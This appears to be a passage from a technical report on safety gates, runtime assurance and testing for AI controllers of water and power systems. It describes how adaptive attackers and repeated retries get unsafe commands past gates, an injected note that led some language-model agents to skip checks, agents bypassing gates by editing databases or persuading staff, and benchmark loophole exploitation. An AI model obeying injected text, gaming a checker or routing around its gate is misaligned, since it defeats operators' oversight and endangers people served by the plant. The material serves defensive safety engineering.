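Hazard analysis is the best available remedy for a controller with few actions. For a pump with one command, the table has four rows, and a team can discuss every cell. An agent that can write and run its own code has no such list of commands, so nobody can complete the table. The operator can make the analysis possible by giving the agent only a short menu of tools, such as "propose a pump speed" and "read the maintenance log". Barrett and colleagues also say their framework does not attempt to address alignment. The operator can use it to specify that the AI must not let the reserve run down before a heatwave, but it can't give a model the goal of complying.

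An agent can also ask for clarification. If the supervisor wants a lower bill, the agent could ask whether it may let the level fall below 6.6 metres. Asking takes seconds and would prevent the most likely misunderstanding. The best time to ask is when the instruction arrives, because someone has time to think about the answer. A question in the middle of an emergency delays the response and may get a careless reply. The main weakness of this approach is that the agent has to recognise a gap in its instructions before it can ask about it. Clarification also doesn't prevent a model that knows the rule from making an exception.

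Explicit priorities are easy to implement, and an auditor can read them. Their main benefit comes before the AI runs, because management and the regulator have to decide in public whether supplying a hospital matters more than lowering bills. Some of them would prefer to avoid that decision. If the aims are unranked, everyone can believe their own comes first, and the AI then trades the aims off using whatever weights an engineer entered.

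Russell proposes learning the objective from what people do. Suppose the staff habitually keep the tank at about 7 metres, although running it at 4 would save 40 euros a day. An algorithm can infer that the extra reserve is worth at least 40 euros a day to them, even if no document mentions it. Russell also cites a result that a machine uncertain about what people value will tend to leave alone the features of the world whose value it doesn't know. An agent like this would have a reason not to touch the alarm settings. So far the result applies mostly to idealised models, and the tests of language-model agents above show that current products can behave very differently.

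A controller that learns its objectives from the staff's choices learns what the staff want, which may be a quiet shift, and little about the interests of the people below the tank. It may also copy habits left over from equipment that the utility replaced long ago. At Yokkaichi the AI used the valves in ways the staff had not thought of, which a controller that copied them might never have done. The most serious gap is in rare events. A utility that has not had a blackout for 20 years has no records of which district its staff would cut off first, so the priorities for a blackout have to come from a written decision.

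Past choices are more useful for finding limits that nobody wrote down. If the log shows the staff paying for a reserve that the rules don't require, an engineer can ask them why. They may have no good reason, or they may remember a heatwave that the hazard analysis missed.

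## Checking each action before it reaches the equipment

A limit that staff have recovered from an old log protects people only if something enforces it. An AI agent may break a rule even after reading it, so the operator needs a safety gate, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it before it reaches the equipment.

Some aircraft already carry such gates. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce a family of gates that work the same way whether the commands come from a person, a conventional program or a neural network.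 An operator can therefore update the AI without verifying the gate again, although the gate will intervene more often if the new version is worse.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the AI with a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module chooses which of the two runs the equipment.

Suppose the utility has replaced the tank's pump with one that delivers up to 12 cubic metres a minute. The trusted controller is a fixed rule that runs the pump at full power below 6 metres and stops it above 7. Every five minutes, the decision module goes through these steps:

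1. It reads the level and the AI's proposed pump speed.
2. It calculates the highest and lowest levels the tank could reach in the next five minutes at that speed, if customers draw anything from 2 to 8 cubic metres a minute.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the tank between 3 and 10 metres from either level, the module sends the AI's speed to the pump.
4. Otherwise, it gives control to the trusted controller.

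At full power and a draw of 2, the level rises a metre in five minutes, so the module blocks full power when the level is above 9 metres.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the trusted controller then stays in control permanently. Their version can return control to the AI. The return rule has to be stricter than the switching rule, or control will keep passing back and forth. If the operator wants at least three intervals without another switch after each return, the AI can regain control only when the tank level is between 5.4 and 7 metres, because in three intervals (15 minutes) the level can rise by up to 3 metres or fall by up to 2.4.

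*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on a simulated small grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 per cent of its target. In one configuration, it brought the voltage to the target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the conventional controller. To test the switch, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy that kept raising the voltage. The module took over after 127 time steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit. Switching that late helps performance because the AI keeps control for as long as possible, but it left less than a hundredth of a second before the limit.

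Simplex depends on accurate readings, a model that covers everything the process can do before the next check, and a trusted controller that works from every state in which it may have to take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the last condition by checking the backup's commands as the system runs instead of proving the backup safe beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the trusted controller doesn't have to match the AI's abilities. For example, the tank's fixed rule ignores electricity prices, which costs money but does not endanger the supply.

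### Filtering the command

A filter leaves the AI in charge and changes its command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function b of the state that is positive inside the range to protect and zero at its edge. The filter releases whichever command is closest to the AI's own and satisfies

db/dt ≥ −αb.

The rate constant α determines how fast the process may approach the edge. The rule rarely restricts the process far from the edge, where b is large, but at the edge b is zero and may not fall further.

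For the tank's upper limit, b = 10 − h, where h is the level in metres. If the pump delivers q and customers draw d, then b changes at the rate −(q − d)/50. With α = 0.1 per minute, the rule becomes

q − d ≤ 50 × 0.1 × (10 − h) = 5(10 − h).

The net inflow, in cubic metres a minute, may therefore be at most 5 times the distance in metres to the 10-metre limit. Suppose the tank is at 9 metres, customers draw 4 cubic metres a minute, and the AI commands full power, which pumps in 12. The net inflow would be 8, so the filter cuts it to 5 by slowing the pump to 9. If the AI keeps commanding full power, the level reaches 9.63 metres after ten minutes and 9.95 after half an hour, but never reaches 10.

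This guarantee fails if the level sensor reads 0.5 metres low. At a true level of 9 metres, the filter receives a reading of 8.5 and permits a net inflow of 7.5 cubic metres a minute, even though its arithmetic is correct. The water passes the tank's limit 11 minutes later, still rising 5 centimetres a minute, and continues towards 10.5 metres. A half-metre safety margin would restore the guarantee but reduce usable storage by 25 cubic metres.

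The filter also needs a figure for the draw, the rate at which customers use water. If it assumes 4 cubic metres a minute and customers use only 2, the tank settles at 10.4 metres, above the limit, so a careful engineer would assume the lowest possible draw when protecting the upper limit. If the filter corrects the pump every five minutes, the water can rise at most half the remaining distance to the limit between corrections. If it corrects the pump only every 12 minutes, it would allow a net inflow of 5 cubic metres a minute at 9 metres, and the level would reach 10.2 metres before the next correction.

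The system can also reach a state in which the filter permits no command. Under the matching rule for the lower limit, the net outflow may be at most 5 times the height above 3 metres. At 3.2 metres that limit is 1, so if customers draw 8 during a heatwave, the pump must deliver at least 7. The new pump can do that, but the old one could deliver at most 5. Designers therefore have to build the barrier around the invariant part of the safe set, where the equipment can still prevent a later violation.

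### Simulating the consequences first

Many actions on an electricity grid, such as opening a circuit breaker, are all-or-nothing, so a filter cannot scale them down. The gate can instead simulate the proposed action and release it only if the result stays within the limits.

The controller that Malik described in April 2026 has a gate that simulates each action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. The most informative test used a small simulated grid that lost a line at the start of each run. Runs lasted up to 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

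| Controller | Steps before collapse or the end | Highest line loading, as a share of the limit | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with gate | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with gate | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The gate tripled the time the grid survived, but lines still went over their limit. Rejecting a harmful action doesn't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded, and a simulation of one step misses overloads that build up later. In the best result, the gate intervened only about once in four runs, so the improvement probably came mostly from the two-level controller, whose upper level plans the layout of the grid. On a much larger grid, the learned controller with no gate also lasted all 200 steps, and its highest loading was 88 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the full design. These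 results suggest that a gate helps a poor controller a lot and a good one only slightly.

TwinGridShield is a gate for language-model agents that propose grid commands. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives its release rule as a product of two tests:

G(x, a) = 1 if the command a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise 0.

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, f̂ is the simulation's prediction of the next state, and S is the safe set. A state is in S only if the grid stays connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the command does not disconnect too many customers. If G is 0, the gate does nothing to the grid, lists the violated limits and refers the matter to a person or another certified controller. Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of S if every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and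 the simulation predicts the next state exactly.

The experiment, published in August 2026, used a standard test grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. In 500 trials that represented an attack, the gate received 421 unsafe proposals and released none of them. A check of the commands' format alone let all 421 through. Rafy had set the random source of the proposals to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, so that percentage is not evidence of how often a real agent would be misled. The same model was used both to run the gate and to classify actions as unsafe, so the trials show only that the software follows its own rule.

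Rafy then introduced errors into the gate's model. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent below those in the model, the gate accepted 30 per cent of unsafe actions. Even a 5 per cent error led it to accept 10 per cent. Errors of up to 20 per cent in the measured loads had less effect, with 5.6 per cent of unsafe actions accepted, because errors in different places partly cancelled out. Line ratings are stored in a database and can easily be out of date. If the database lists a rating of 100 megawatts for an ageing line that can carry only 80, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 on it.

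A correct simulation can also be out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose a gate approves five minutes of full pumping when the tank is at 8.5 metres, because the level can reach 9.5 at most. If the command waits in a queue while the tank rises to 9.3, the same five minutes could take it to 10.3. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), on excavators that follow plans from a language model, cites the same problem in computer security to justify a second check at the moment of dispatch.

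Code written by an agent can also be hard to check before it runs. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent writes programs for a physics laboratory, and a filter runs each one in a simulator before issuing the token that the hardware requires. This check can guarantee safety only if a program's hardware operations don't depend on measurements it takes while running. It therefore couldn't guarantee the safety of a program that pumps until the sensor shows 9 metres. An operator would do better to check each pump command as it arrives than to approve the whole program.

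### A gate that reads what the AI reads

All three designs assume that the gate receives accurate data about the process. If the level sensor sticks at 6 metres while the tank is at 9.8, the filter calculates that a net inflow of 20 would be acceptable and releases the AI's request for full power. The gate and the AI agree only because they share the sensor. This is a common-cause failure, and a better calculation inside the gate would not prevent it.

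Suppose a gate misses only 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands when its data are right, but 2 per cent of unsafe commands result from a false reading that the gate also uses. It then misses

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about 1 in 48. Making the gate ten times as accurate on good data barely changes this, and the extra engineering would be money badly spent. The result also affects the safety integrity level an operator can claim for the gate.

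Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a more general version of this point for mobile networks. If an attacker can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, any monitor limited to those measurements has to interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one. More computing power doesn't help, and neither do digital signatures, which can confirm who sent a reading but not that it is true. Measurements the attacker can't alter can help a great deal. In Al-Eryani's example, three of them raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

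In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the uncertainty limits the gate. If two situations look identical but require different decisions, the gate can approve the useful action in the safe one with a probability of at most ᾱ, its permitted risk of admitting unsafe actions. A gate with a permitted risk of 5 per cent can therefore approve the action in at most 5 per cent of such safe cases. If the tank's sensor may be stuck, no setting of the gate both allows fast refilling and prevents an overflow.

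Checking an AI against more models doesn't necessarily make the check more independent. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, compared an AI's demand forecasts with those of five separately trained models. The comparison flagged only 19 per cent of the AI's own forecasting errors, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Learned simulators could have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that shared data and internal representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together. They add that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. An AI that searches for the cheapest command its gate will pass could similarly find the gate's errors, without any intention to deceive.

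### Xia's gate with separate evidence

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) is the most direct test of shared data. It concerns a local electricity network with 26 solar installations. The operator has limited how much power they may export, and receives requests for groups of them to export more. Extra exports raise the voltage, which must stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. Xia simulated a "true" network that neither the operator nor the gates could inspect, and gave the operator a separate model with its own measurements and records. Xia designed the 1,654 requests to be difficult. About half were unsafe, and all the safe ones would have brought the voltage to within 1 per cent of the limit.

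An ordinary gate in this study estimates the state of the network, tests the measurements for inconsistencies, simulates the request and approves it if no voltage goes over the limit. With untampered data, it approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of safe ones. The simulated attacker controlled the data from the solar installations and sent false values that were consistent with one another. The tests for inconsistencies detected little, and the gate approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests.

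Xia's own gate starts with the same checks and adds evidence from household smart meters, which the attacker does not control. It works as follows:

1. The gate picks four metering points where the request should raise the voltage most. It ranks them by the predicted rise, because an attacker could hide the critical point by falsifying the estimated voltage.
2. It reads those meters and adds the predicted rise to each reading.
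3. It rejects the request if any of the sums is over the limit.
4. It carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change at the meters with the prediction. If they differ too much, the model of the network is probably wrong, and the gate rejects the rest.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
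| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary gate that asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Xia's gate | 3.1% | 22% |

A wider margin worked much worse than separate evidence. The 1 per cent margin rejected every safe request in the test and still let through seven times as many unsafe ones as Xia's gate did. Asking the compromised source a second time barely helped.

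How a gate used the extra evidence mattered nearly as much as having it. Xia also added the four meter readings to the false data from which the ordinary gate estimated the state of the network. When both gates were adjusted to reject about the same share of safe requests, the ordinary gate with the added readings approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, while the direct check, run without the trial step, approved 8 per cent. The true readings had corrected only about a sixth of the error in the ordinary gate's estimate.

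The tank's level sensor is stuck at 6 metres, while a separate pressure gauge at the base shows 9.4. At the usual draw, five minutes of full power would add 0.8 metres. A gate that averages the two readings starts from 7.7, predicts 8.5 and approves the action. A gate that applies the limit to the gauge reading alone predicts 10.2 and refuses. For a safety decision, it makes sense to rely on the trusted instrument alone, even though averaging often estimates the level better when both instruments are working properly.

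Separate evidence helped less against mistakes in the records. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and Xia's gate approved 12 per cent. The smart meters were independent of the attacker, but interpreting their readings relied on the same records, which list the phase each meter is on. An operator therefore has to check what each piece of evidence depends on, including any lookup table used to interpret it.

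### Attackers who adapt

The 3.1 per cent applies to an attack aimed at the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker study each gate and choose the attack most likely to get past it. At first, 87 per cent of unsafe requests got through Xia's gate. The meter readings were still correct, but the gate calculated the expected voltage rise partly from data the attacker controlled. Xia changed the calculation to start from the operator's settings. After that, adapted attacks got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past Xia's gate and 78 per cent past the gate that had mixed the meter readings into its estimate.

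Twenty per cent is a weak result for a safety device, though only 1.7 per cent of requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5 per cent got through. The attacker in the study had a full description of the gate and its settings, which few real intruders would have at first. But the search covered only a fixed set of attacks, so a better one may exist. The 20 per cent figure is more useful to an operator that expects skilled attackers, and the 3.1 per cent figure to one worried about an attacker who has prepared for ordinary gates.

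An AI can wear down a gate without any attack if it may keep trying. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe actions, and its errors on different proposals are independent. Wan and colleagues calculate that an agent which submits ten unsafe proposals will get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

After 50 attempts, the probability is 92 per cent. Agents normally retry after a refusal. Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate first work out the complete set of permitted actions and control the risk that any of them is unsafe. The tank's filter already does this by calculating one maximum speed, which repeated requests don't change. A gate that tests proposals one at a time should at least limit the number of attempts.

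### Injected instructions and voluntary checks

Corrupted data can mislead both the AI and the gate, but an instruction injected into text, such as a work order, a supplier's manual or an alarm comment, affects only an AI that reads it. A gate that checks a command's physical effects is unaffected by the wording. In Rafy's trials, a filter that searched for suspicious phrases let through 210 of the 421 unsafe commands because it recognised only two of the four simulated styles of attack.

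Xia tested whether an agent would check the data without being forced to by having three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) handle requests in the same simulated network. The models could consult the estimate, the simulation and the smart meters. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, but they read the meters in at least 89 per cent of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack caused a violation.

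Then Xia added a note, apparently from the company that manages the solar installations, stating that verification was not required. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, while Opus ignored the note. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions did not clearly help. When Xia applied the separate gate to the agents' decisions, it stopped every violation the note had caused.

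In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93 per cent of runs and Sonnet in all of them, even though nothing forced them to. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce their violations, since nearly all of those that remained were commands the gate had wrongly approved. Compulsion did make a difference when Xia tested a simple program that never called the gate. All 52 of the unsafe requests it submitted under attack went through when use of the gate was voluntary, and none did when it was compulsory. The operator can't know in advance whether its next model will behave like Haiku and Sonnet or like this program, and the cheating rates in software tests give little reason for optimism. Compulsion reduced the share of safe exports that went through by between 2 and 5 percentage points, which is a reasonable loss for the added protection.

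All these agents came from one developer, and the attackers did not adapt to them. The results are encouraging for three models in November 2026 but provide little evidence about agents in general.

### The cost of needless blocking

A gate that blocks everything would prevent every unsafe action and also make the AI useless. The amount of needless blocking an operator should accept depends on how often the process runs near its limits and on the consequences of a refusal.

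Suppose the network operator receives 1,000 export requests a year, of which 100 would end within 1 per cent of the voltage limit, 50 on the safe side and 50 on the unsafe side. Xia's gate would needlessly reject about 11 of the 50 safe ones, compared with one or two for the ordinary gate. Further from the limit, it almost never rejects a safe request. A person would therefore have to review about ten more requests a year. With genuine data and correct records, Xia's gate adds very little protection, because the ordinary gate would approve only one or two of the 50 unsafe requests, and none that would break the limit by a wide margin. Under the attack, the ordinary gate would approve about 47 of them. The separate evidence is worth the extra reviews if the operator thinks that false data or wrong records are at all likely.

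More evidence can also increase needless rejections. When Xia's gate used 16 meters instead of one, the share of unsafe requests it approved under attack fell from 19 to 0.2 per cent, but needless rejections rose from 11 to 37 per cent. Each extra meter is another chance for a small error to push a reading over the limit. Better meters would reduce both unsafe approvals and needless rejections.

Bahi and Masrur compared two other approaches on a simulated rural network in which one AI forecasts, another estimates voltages and a third issues commands. A filter that adjusted every command kept all voltages within their limits over 16 test days, but it discarded 50.0 megawatt-hours of renewable energy. A more selective gate, which intervened only when it detected something wrong in the AIs' messages, also prevented every violation and discarded 32.7 megawatt-hours, compared with 30.0 for a controller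 with perfect information. The gate did better on these figures, but it depends on detection, and it mostly failed to notice messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. An operator that can accept losing some solar power might reasonably prefer the constant filter, which doesn't need to detect anything, at least until it has a record of how often the gate's detector misses real faults.

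Blocking an action can be dangerous when the process is already outside its safe limits. Suppose a power line carries 120 per cent of its limit and an action would reduce this to 105 per cent. TwinGridShield's rule releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, so it would block the action and leave the line at 120 per cent. A second rule for emergencies could release an action if it would leave a smaller violation than doing nothing. This rule can compare violations using the strict order of priorities that management agreed for the AI. Every block also needs a fallback that keeps the service running.

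### What a gate cannot check

A gate enforces only the limits someone has set. The tank's filter, for example, would not stop the AI from running down the reserve to save electricity. TwinGridShield checks flows on lines but not voltages, and it doesn't model how one failure spreads to others. Rafy also notes that a gate of this type can't detect whether a command's purpose is legitimate. An attacker who gets an agent to pump only at the most expensive hours could double the electricity bill without breaking a physical limit.

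Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own. A gate that looks one step ahead may approve removing one line for maintenance, then a second, then a third, until the grid could no longer survive a fault. Checking each action against the N−1 rule would catch this example, but not a series whose harm depends on something outside the model, such as sending the only repair crew to the far end of the network.

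A gate that can only release or block commands cannot supply an action the AI fails to propose. If the AI leaves the pump off as the level falls, the gate has no command to block. The filter and the Simplex module can handle this case because they monitor the level continuously and can start the pump themselves. TwinGridShield would need a separate controller to do this.

The gate also cannot check actions that bypass it. An agent that needs approval to send a pump command may still be able to edit the database of line ratings, change an alarm threshold or write a convincing message to the staff, and each of these can lead to a physical action later. The operator should therefore keep the gate's limits, model and software where neither the agent nor its vendor's remote connection can change them, and treat an edit to a line rating as seriously as a command to a breaker.

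Finally, a released command may not have its intended effect. If a contactor has welded shut, the pump keeps running after the filter sends a stop command, and the filter can do nothing more. The separately wired float switch would help only if it cuts the power by a different route.

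## Testing the system before it goes live

To check whether the float switch has its own way of cutting the power, an operator can hold the contactor closed, lift the float and see whether the pump stops. Testing an AI takes longer, because there are far more situations to try and some are too dangerous to create on a working plant. Engineers therefore test in stages, starting by adding real equipment and giving the AI authority to act only at the end. CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on test infrastructure, where crude models allow quick repetition, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to production.

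### Four stages

In simulation, the AI runs the pump in a computer model of the tank, and engineers can test it against a heatwave, a stuck sensor and a failed pump in one afternoon. This reveals major errors while they are easy to fix. It misses problems that the model leaves out, such as wear in the pump or readings that arrive late. The project should stop if the AI, after repeated correction, still breaks a limit in conditions that the existing controller handles, or if it saves no money in scenarios it was not tuned on.

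Next, engineers connect the real controller, safety gate and communication links to the simulated tank. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and it reveals faults where the parts join, which can exist even if each program has passed every test on its own. For example, the AI might send the number 9, meaning 9 cubic metres a minute, and the controller might read it as 9 per cent of full power. A pump that can deliver 12 cubic metres a minute would then deliver about 1.1, and with 4 being drawn from the tank, the level would fall almost 6 centimetres a minute.

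A fault of this type occurred in a 2026 grid-control contest that involved only software. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that estimated how power would redistribute after a change to the grid. On the researchers' own computers, the controller updated these estimates as the grid's layout changed. On the contest platform, the same code read an object that the platform never updated, so it kept using figures for the original layout.

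Hardware-in-the-loop tests still leave out the real water and the staff. The project should stop if unplugging the AI leaves the pump without a controller, or if the longest delay exceeds the time available to act.

The third stage, often called shadow running, gives the AI live readings but no connection to the pump. The existing controller runs the pump while the AI records the commands it would have sent. CISA's sequence has no such stage, but it is an inexpensive way to find out how the AI performs on real data. It is a nearly complete test of a demand forecast, because the forecast doesn't change how much water people use, but it doesn't test the effects of a controller's own commands. If the AI would have pumped 6 cubic metres a minute for an hour while the existing controller pumped 4, the water level in the tank would have ended up 2.4 metres higher under the AI. From then on, the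 AI is responding to levels that its own commands would not have produced. The project should stop if the safety gate would regularly have blocked the AI in ordinary weather, or if engineers cannot explain why its commands differ from the existing controller's.

In the last stage of testing, the AI gets limited control of the live system. For example, it might run the pump at between 3 and 5 cubic metres a minute on weekday mornings while someone watches. This shows the real effects of its commands, including slow ones such as wear from frequent changes of speed. It misses rare events, and staff who know a trial is under way will probably watch more closely than they would a year later. The trial should end if the system leaves the safe set or the fallback fails to take over, even if no harm results. Managers should write down these conditions beforehand, because after spending a lot of money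 they will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

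p ≈ 3/n.

The switch that protects the houses below the tank has a target of at most 1 failure in 2,000 demands, so showing that it meets the target takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. If the switch fails once, the operator needs about 9,500 trials in total. For equipment in continuous use, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T on the failure rate after T hours without a failure. Showing a rate of at most 1 failure in 10 million hours therefore takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

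The tank faces a real demand once every ten years, so waiting for 6,000 of them would take 60,000 years, and the operator has to create them instead. Pooling records from many sites helps with continuous operation, since 100 sites could collect the 3,400 years of records in 34 years. But the sites would all have to run the same version of the AI, and an update restarts the count unless someone can show that it doesn't affect safety. The trials must also be independent, so running the same heatwave through a deterministic controller 10,000 times counts as only one trial.

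The limit also applies to AI agents. The three Claude models in Xia's experiment had no violations across 174 unsafe requests, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the violation rate. Xia uses a slightly stricter convention and gives 2.1 per cent. A perfect score on that many requests is therefore compatible with a violation rate of about one in 50.

### When the trials are simulated

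A computer can run 6,000 trials quickly, but they count only as far as the simulator is right. Suppose a share ε of real demands involves something the simulator leaves out, and that in the worst case the AI fails in all of them. Then

p ≤ (1 − ε) × 3/n + ε.

If the simulator leaves out 1 in 1,000 real demands, no number of clean runs can bring the bound below about 1 in 1,000, which is twice the target. The operator needs evidence from outside the simulator that the simulator covers the conditions the system will meet in service. This evidence is easy to collect for the tank, where staff can compare one equation with years of level readings, but much harder to collect for a grid.

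Even within a single simulator, results can differ between sets of cases. Xia adjusted several gates to reject 10 per cent of safe requests in one half of the simulated cases, but the same settings rejected 15 to 18 per cent in the other half.

Simulations sometimes fail to produce a result. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes tests of a grid controller after the loss of each of 20 large generators and each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines. All the generator tests produced a result, but the calculation failed in 19 of the 20 line tests. The paper attributes these failures to the solver rather than the controller. That may be correct, but Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) note in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* that a simulation can also fail because of a real instability or a wrong parameter. Whatever the cause, only one trial provides evidence about line losses, and an operator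 should treat the other 19 results as missing.

### Benchmarks for AI that runs grids

Researchers often test grid controllers on Grid2Op, a simulation platform from the French grid operator RTE. Each run simulates between a week and a month, and the controller acts every five simulated minutes. It can switch lines, rearrange substations or adjust generators while demand changes and lines fail. A run ends early if the grid collapses.

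In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) combined a neural network with a search through possible future actions on a small grid with 14 substations. Their best version survived 98.4 per cent of a 28-day run on average, compared with 10.5 per cent for a controller that did nothing. That average could mean that every run ended about ten and a half hours early or that one run in 64 collapsed at the start, and an operator would want to know which. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient, and suggest that the system's performance may come more from the search and the engineering rules than from what the network learned.

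Other studies have also found weaknesses in learned controllers. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), a greedy search on a grid with 36 substations scored about 30 per cent higher than a standard learned controller. The search took 184 milliseconds per step and the learned controller took 4, but the difference hardly matters when actions are five minutes apart. In *MARL2GRID-TR* (2026), Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues divided grids among several learning agents, as real grids are divided among control centres, and found that current methods struggled.

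Krame Kadurha and colleagues used no learned decision rule in their contest entry because the learned parts they tried brought no detectable benefit. On a grid with 118 substations, their controller completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the final test. In the team's own runs, it failed 58 times out of 764. In 51 of these failures, the simulator reported an error, such as finding no workable power flow. In the other seven, the generators could not make the required adjustments.

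Part of this success came from a rule of the contest. The simulator attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but it cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one of these lines disconnected in each of the three regions. Over the 764 runs it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers turned this tactic off. The researchers disclose the tactic and warn that a real attacker could choose another line and exploit the lost redundancy. A learning algorithm could find the same loophole without anyone noticing, and its high score would then be weak evidence that it can withstand attacks.

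Two related benchmarks test whether language-model agents can carry out the studies that engineers do. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) covers steady conditions, and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers the seconds after a disturbance.

| Task | Results | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 20 worst of 1,035 double line outages, with 80 checks allowed | GPT-5.5 found 30% of them; a simple rule found 52% | Some agents checked too few cases or never submitted their findings |
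| Repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing four settings | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6: 10 of 10 runs; Haiku 4.5: 9 of 10 | Haiku once used up its five attempts |
| Pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and compare remedies | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5: 10 of 10; Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6: 9; Haiku 4.5: 7; Qwen 7B: 0 | Haiku and Qwen mostly had trouble operating the simulation software |

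The simple rule in the first task ranks pairs of lines by how heavily loaded they were before the outage. Without that rule as a comparison, GPT-5.5's score of 30 per cent would look good next to the 8 per cent for random choice. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer after finding the dangerous outages, although the tools allowed it. The test also leaves out voltage limits, so an agent could score perfectly and still miss a voltage collapse.

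The ten-run results are encouraging but prove little about reliability. The 3/n approximation is rough for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate after ten successes. The prompt for the third task also set out the work in seven steps, which a control room might not be able to do in an unfamiliar emergency. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of industrial data, suggests where to look for remaining weaknesses. Several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several, often after retrieving the evidence they needed.

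An operator needs results for its own combination of model, instructions and tools. In July 2026 the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, which CESER launched in April to test AI that supports energy operations and planning. Its "configuration transfer" tests change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect. Its "limit discovery" tests make a scenario harder until the model fails. For the tank, engineers could raise the draw in steps of one cubic metre per minute until the agent let the level fall below 3 metres. The Stormbreaker announcement gives no test results.

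Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes STAISYS, a project that places AI in emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them. Researchers have also run adversarial tests in simulated control rooms. Xia cites one in which language-model agents lost critical safety functions.

### Proving what a neural network will do

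Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case in a stated range, which no number of trials can do. Consider a small neural network that sets the pump's speed q from the level h. It has two neurons of a common type, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, the network is

q = 12 − 4[h − 5]₊ + 4[h − 8]₊.

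It runs the pump at full power below 5 metres, slows it steadily between 5 and 8, and stops it above 8. If it acts every five minutes and customers draw d cubic metres a minute, the next level is

h′ = h + 0.1(q − d).

Assume that d is always between 2 and 8. Each neuron is either on or off, which leaves three cases to check.

| Level now | Neurons on | Level after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 metres | Neither | 3.4 to 6.0 metres |
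| 5 to 8 metres | The first | 5.4 to 7.8 metres |
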